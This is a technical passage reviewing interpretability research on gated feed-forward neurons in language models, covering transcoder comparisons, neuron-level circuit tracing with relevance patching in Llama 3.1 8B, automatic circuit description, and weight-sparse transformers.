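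These features also reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start. In transcoders with 32,000 features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about 9,800 features had a close match in another run, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. With a million features, 22,000 had a close match in another run, and 10,500 of those matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer. That seems too strong for the widest transcoders, where about half of the recurring features didn't match a neuron.

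Their results also support the view that a neuron combines several concepts. At the top of its activation range, a neuron was about as easy to tell apart from others as a transcoder feature, but neurons did noticeably worse when they sampled from the whole range. They also checked 1,500 two-word phrases. The strongest example for the best-matching transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons.

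The two views are compatible. A neuron's activation is one number, so whatever triggers it, the neuron writes the same down weights, scaled by that number. If those weights promote three groups of tokens, the neuron can't promote one group without the others. In that sense the unit of computation is the neuron rather than the individual output channel. The channels in its gate weights are alternative triggers for the same output, and a person may well need to describe each one separately. Other neurons can cancel the parts of its output that a particular task doesn't need, so its role in that task may be clearer than any general description of it.

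### A procedure for reading a neuron

1. Fold the normalization gains into the gate and up weights before comparing any weight vectors. These weights read the stream after the gains have scaled it, while the down weights write to it directly. With up weights (1, 1), down weights (1, −1) and gains of 4 and 1, the up–down cosine is 0 before folding and 0.51 afterwards, enough to turn an "orthogonal" neuron into an enrichment neuron. Dam and Gopalakrishnan include the gains when they decide whether a neuron strengthens or weakens what it reads. For models with output norms, multiply the down weights by the output gains as well.

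2. Fix a sign convention and report it. One option is to flip the up and down weights together wherever necessary to make the neuron's largest activation positive. In many of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, one sign had much larger activations than the other and was often easier to interpret.

3. Record the gate and up inputs separately. Count how often each of the four sign combinations occurs, and read examples from each one, including moderate activations as well as the strongest.

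4. Multiply each activation by the length of the down weights before comparing it with another neuron's. In models with output norms, use the down weights with the output gains included, and divide by the root mean square of the layer's output at that token.

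## Tracing circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B

A neuron's weights and activations show what it can do, but not whether it matters for a particular output. Circuit tracing starts from the output and works back to the units that produced it. Researchers have mostly traced circuits through the features of SAEs or transcoders, because they expected single neurons to be too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) traces circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and finds that they are about as small as those made of SAE features.

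### How to score a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Its nodes are units such as neurons, and its edges are the effects of one unit on another. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes.

To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues fixed every unit outside it at that unit's average value over a dataset. They then measured m, the logit of the correct next word minus the logit of a wrong one, and computed

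faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything fixed) ÷ (m of the full model − m with everything fixed)

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit fixed and the rest of the model intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0.5 with everything fixed. If m is 3.65 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. If m is 0.85 with only the circuit fixed, completeness is 0.1, so the rest of the model can do little of the task alone.

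The main test was subject-verb agreement, with four sentence templates from an earlier benchmark by Marks and colleagues. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has". Each sentence is paired with one that switches the subject between singular and plural, here "The secretary near the cars". For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. They gave every unit an attribution score, which estimates how much the unit's change between the two sentences contributes to m, and built the circuit from the units with the highest scores.

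### Neurons and layer outputs

The neurons take their values from an elementwise product, and the down projection then maps them to the layer's outputs without applying an elementwise nonlinearity. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the neuron basis is privileged and the output basis is not.

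Because the down projection is linear, a gradient-based score for the whole layer has the same total whether it is summed over neurons or over output coordinates. Only the distribution of that total can differ. A change in a single neuron's activation takes one node to represent in the neuron basis, but the neuron's down weights spread it over as many as 4,096 output coordinates, each with a small part of the score. Consistent with this, the measured scores varied more between neurons than between output coordinates, with more extreme values. The highest-scoring neurons were also spread through the model's depth, while the highest-scoring output coordinates came mostly from the last two layers.

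### Attribution through a gate

These first circuits used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between the two sentences' activations. With this method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with relevance patching (RelP), which they and *RelP* (2025) developed at the same time.

RelP runs the model normally, then computes gradients as if most of the model's nonlinear steps were multiplications by constants. It holds the RMSNorm divisor, the attention weights, and the sigmoid inside SiLU fixed at their values for the current text. Freezing these values affects only the scores, and the resulting circuits are still tested in the original model. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments.

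When its sigmoid is frozen at s, a SwiGLU neuron's value is s times the gate input times the up input. Because the two inputs are multiplied, attributions computed with a plain gradient add up to twice the neuron's value. Suppose an attention head contributes 2 to the gate input and 1 to the up input, and an earlier neuron contributes 0 and 2. The gate input is 2, the up input is 3, and s is 0.88, so the neuron's value is 5.28. Multiplying each contribution by its gradient gives the head 0.88 × (2 × 3 + 2 × 1) = 7.05 and the earlier neuron 0.88 × (0 × 3 + 2 × 2) = 3.52. These add up to about 10.6 instead of 5.28.

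RelP therefore halves the gradient through the product, which gives 3.52 for the head and 1.76 for the earlier neuron, with the correct total of 5.28. Of the neuron's value, 1.76 is the product of the head's gate and up contributions, and 3.52 is the product of the head's gate contribution and the earlier neuron's up contribution. The half rule credits the head with all of the first part and splits the second equally between the head and the earlier neuron. Sharkey used the same pairwise terms to analyse bilinear layers.

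Because the sigmoid is frozen, the score divides up a neuron's current value but doesn't predict what a small change would do. At a gate input of −2, SiLU's slope is 0.12 with the sigmoid frozen, but its true slope is −0.09. The error matters most for closed gates, whose activations are usually small.

With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAE features. RelP improved the circuits of SAEs trained on layer outputs only slightly, and those of SAEs trained on the residual stream not at all, so neurons matched SAE features mainly because the neuron circuits improved.

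Separate tests on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models suggest that RelP's scores are accurate. *RelP* compared the scores with the effects of replacing activations. They matched these effects better than attribution patching's scores did, especially for the residual stream and the feed-forward layers' outputs. The evidence is weaker on a public benchmark that scores whole attention heads and layers. Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method there, but its average error of 0.08 is the same as that of a simpler gradient method.

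The neurons' advantage over layer outputs also held when the researchers scored units using single sentences, with zero as the reference value. With this reference, a unit's score is its activation times its gradient, which doesn't depend on the arbitrary sign and scale of a gated neuron.

The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons have up to 500,000 connections between them, and reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 of these.

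### The Dallas circuit

Arora and colleagues then looked at how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had studied the same question in a different model, using transcoders that write to several layers, and found that that model first works out "Texas" and then "Austin".

Using RelP, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. To interpret them, they used descriptions that Choi and colleagues had generated automatically. A language model proposed 20 descriptions of what activates each neuron, a second model tried to predict the neuron's activations from each description, and the description with the best predictions was kept. Arora and colleagues then selected 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted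 them by hand into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Example | Description of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | L19/N2520− | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | L19/N4478+ | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | L5/N8659+ | various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | L21/N3093+ | (none given) |
| Say a capital | 4 | L23/N8079− | "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | L30/N8371+ | words ending in "un" |

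(L19/N2520 is neuron 2520 in layer 19, counting from 0.)

The groups match those Lindsey and colleagues found. To test them, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "State" could change the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state.

The researchers scaled the activation of a single neuron, L23/N8079−, by factors from 0 to 2 in 50 questions of this kind. In most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore plays a consistent part in the second step of the reasoning.

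These interventions are better evidence than the groups' names. The selection favoured neurons with meaningful descriptions, so the 23 were likely to seem easy to interpret, and the other 234 may not be. The researchers also knew from Lindsey and colleagues' results which groups to look for.

### Why each neuron has a plus or minus label

The sign after a neuron's number shows whether the label refers to its positive or negative activations, which Choi and colleagues described separately. A gated neuron needs both labels because, unlike an ungated one, it can be as strongly negative as positive.

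Neuron 11158 in layer 30, for example, is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns, so a single description of the neuron would have to cover both.

The sign of a gated neuron is a convention, so a published label such as L23/N8079− is meaningful only for a particular set of stored weights.

### Do small circuits show that the neurons are privileged?

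The equations of a gated layer already make its neurons architecturally privileged. The small circuits also suggest that the trained model concentrates the computation for a task in a few neurons. If the neuron axes were arbitrary, each change in the hidden vector would be spread over thousands of neurons, and a circuit of 200 would not be enough. The most direct control would be to rotate the hidden vector at random and trace the circuits again. The comparison with layer outputs is a reasonable substitute, but layer outputs have 4,096 coordinates instead of 14,336 and come after the down projection.

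Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of layer-output coordinates in the smaller model, and substantially smaller in the larger one. But the gains in Gemma 2's output norms give the output coordinates architectural privilege too, and their circuits were still large, so architectural privilege evidently doesn't guarantee small circuits. One plausible reason is that a gain only rescales a coordinate, whereas the product in a gated layer lets each neuron respond to particular inputs.

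The results also can't show whether gating helps, because Llama and Gemma are both gated and nobody ran the test on an ungated model trained the same way. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers may let a model represent more features without becoming less sparse.

The comparison with SAEs is narrower than the main result suggests. All the Llama SAEs were eight times as wide as the residual stream. For the smaller Gemma model, the researchers tried SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features and found little difference, so width probably isn't decisive. But they describe neurons in the Gemma models as approaching or competing with SAE features, which is a weaker result than in Llama. SAE circuits could also include a node for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, a remainder that neuron circuits don't have. This node can make a circuit more faithful, but nobody can interpret it.

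For the Dallas question and the other case studies, the researchers removed twelve neurons by hand. These neurons were active in every dataset and at many token positions, so they seemed to carry no information about a particular task. The model may still need them, as it needs massive activations that hardly vary from text to text. The remaining circuit is therefore better understood as only the task-specific part of what the model uses to answer.

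The largest limitation is the benchmark. Every sentence in a template has the same grammar and word positions, which makes it much easier for one set of neurons to work for all of them.

### Replies and partial replications

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied neuron circuits for individual examples, using 1,000 examples from six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. Disabling a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than disabling another task's circuit, so the circuits were specific to their tasks. But the neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only a small part of each example's circuit. A small circuit for one prompt may therefore reveal little about how the model handles the task in general.

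Prompted partly by these neuron circuits, Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders add to circuit analysis beyond what neurons provide, and found mixed results. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the most active neurons at each token. This made the model's predictions much worse, but training a linear map on each layer's output brought them closer to the original model's predictions than transcoders did. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, neurons accounted for less of the influence on the output than one family of transcoders, but no less than another family.

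They also found a case where neurons were too coarse. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active, but each had several meanings and none was specific to red. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons and represented "red" more cleanly.

Arithmetic gives the clearest support for analyzing single neurons. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the sum, they found a neuron whose attribution score almost always separated sums with that digit from the others. As a check, they searched for neurons that tracked the remainder after dividing by 3, 7 or 9, which should play no part in decimal addition, and found none.

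Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), the same neurons handle questions about months, weekdays and hours. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing the features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

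*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post, describes a smaller experiment on Gemma 2 2B, prompted by the objection that Arora and colleagues explain their circuits through a few hand-picked neurons. Most of the model's neurons were active on many tokens and had no clear meaning, but a few had large effects. In a prompt whose answer was Austin, changing one neuron's activation raised the probability of "Sacramento" from near zero to 15.4%. The neurons with the largest estimated effects also tended to have sharper activation peaks than average, which made them easier to interpret when the author compared similar prompts. The author spent about 20 hours on the project and calls the results exploratory.

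### Describing circuits automatically

The addition neurons also show that an automatic description can miss what a neuron does in arithmetic. L21/N10677− contributes almost only when the sum ends in 1, but its description, which comes from general text, is about the word "and" before lists.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced both these descriptions and the manual grouping. It first traces a neuron circuit for each prompt, then gives each neuron two profiles. The input profile shows how much each earlier token contributes to the neuron's activation, and the output profile shows how much the neuron contributes to each candidate next token.

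The input profile matters because the cause of an activation is often far away in the text. In the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the preceding eight tokens were enough to explain most neurons' activations. That context became increasingly inadequate in later layers, so someone reading only a few words around a strong activation could easily miss its cause.

ADAG groups neurons with similar profiles. For each pair, it computes the cosine similarity of the input profiles and of the output profiles, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab ÷ (a + b). Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.18, so two neurons that respond to the same tokens but have different effects usually end up in different groups. A language model then describes each group, and a second model scores the description by predicting the profiles from it.

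On eight groups made by hand for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for a human expert's descriptions. The scores are correlations between predicted and actual profiles. The comparison is biased towards the language model, because it had 20 attempts at each description and kept the highest-scoring one.

ADAG also recovered the Dallas circuit without manual grouping or labelling. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues disabled a group that ADAG had linked to capital cities, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Disabling a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. People still chose the number of groups, which was 64 here.

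A more practical test used a prompt that made the model give dangerous medical advice in 28% of its responses. Disabling 13 neurons that responded to the word "pills" raised the rate to 88%, so these neurons normally help the model avoid such advice. The share of incoherent responses also rose, from 5% to 21%, which suggests that the neurons have other functions too.

### Training a model to have meaningful coordinates

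In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took the opposite approach, training small models on Python code and setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every optimizer step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few residual coordinates.

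Requiring almost all weights to be zero privileges the residual coordinates as well as the neurons. In an ordinary pre-norm model, the weights can absorb a rotation of the residual stream. In a sparse model, absorbing that rotation would make most of the weights nonzero, which the training rule forbids. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights also made the residual activations sparser, as measured by kurtosis. They didn't compare this with kurtosis along randomly rotated axes, but the training rule gives a clear reason for features to line up with the residual coordinates.

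On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models with the same training loss. One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. This circuit needs only 12 nodes and 9 connections, whereas the agreement circuits in Llama needed about 100,000 connections.

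Gao and colleagues also used their understanding of a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a bracket signal over the text, so they expected long lists to weaken the signal and cause errors. Long lists did cause errors, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

The method is impractical for large models because it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues doubt that it will ever approach ordinary efficiency. They also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed the ordinary model's prediction as intended. Even in the sparse models, some concepts were spread over several nodes that also had other functions,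 especially in the harder tasks.
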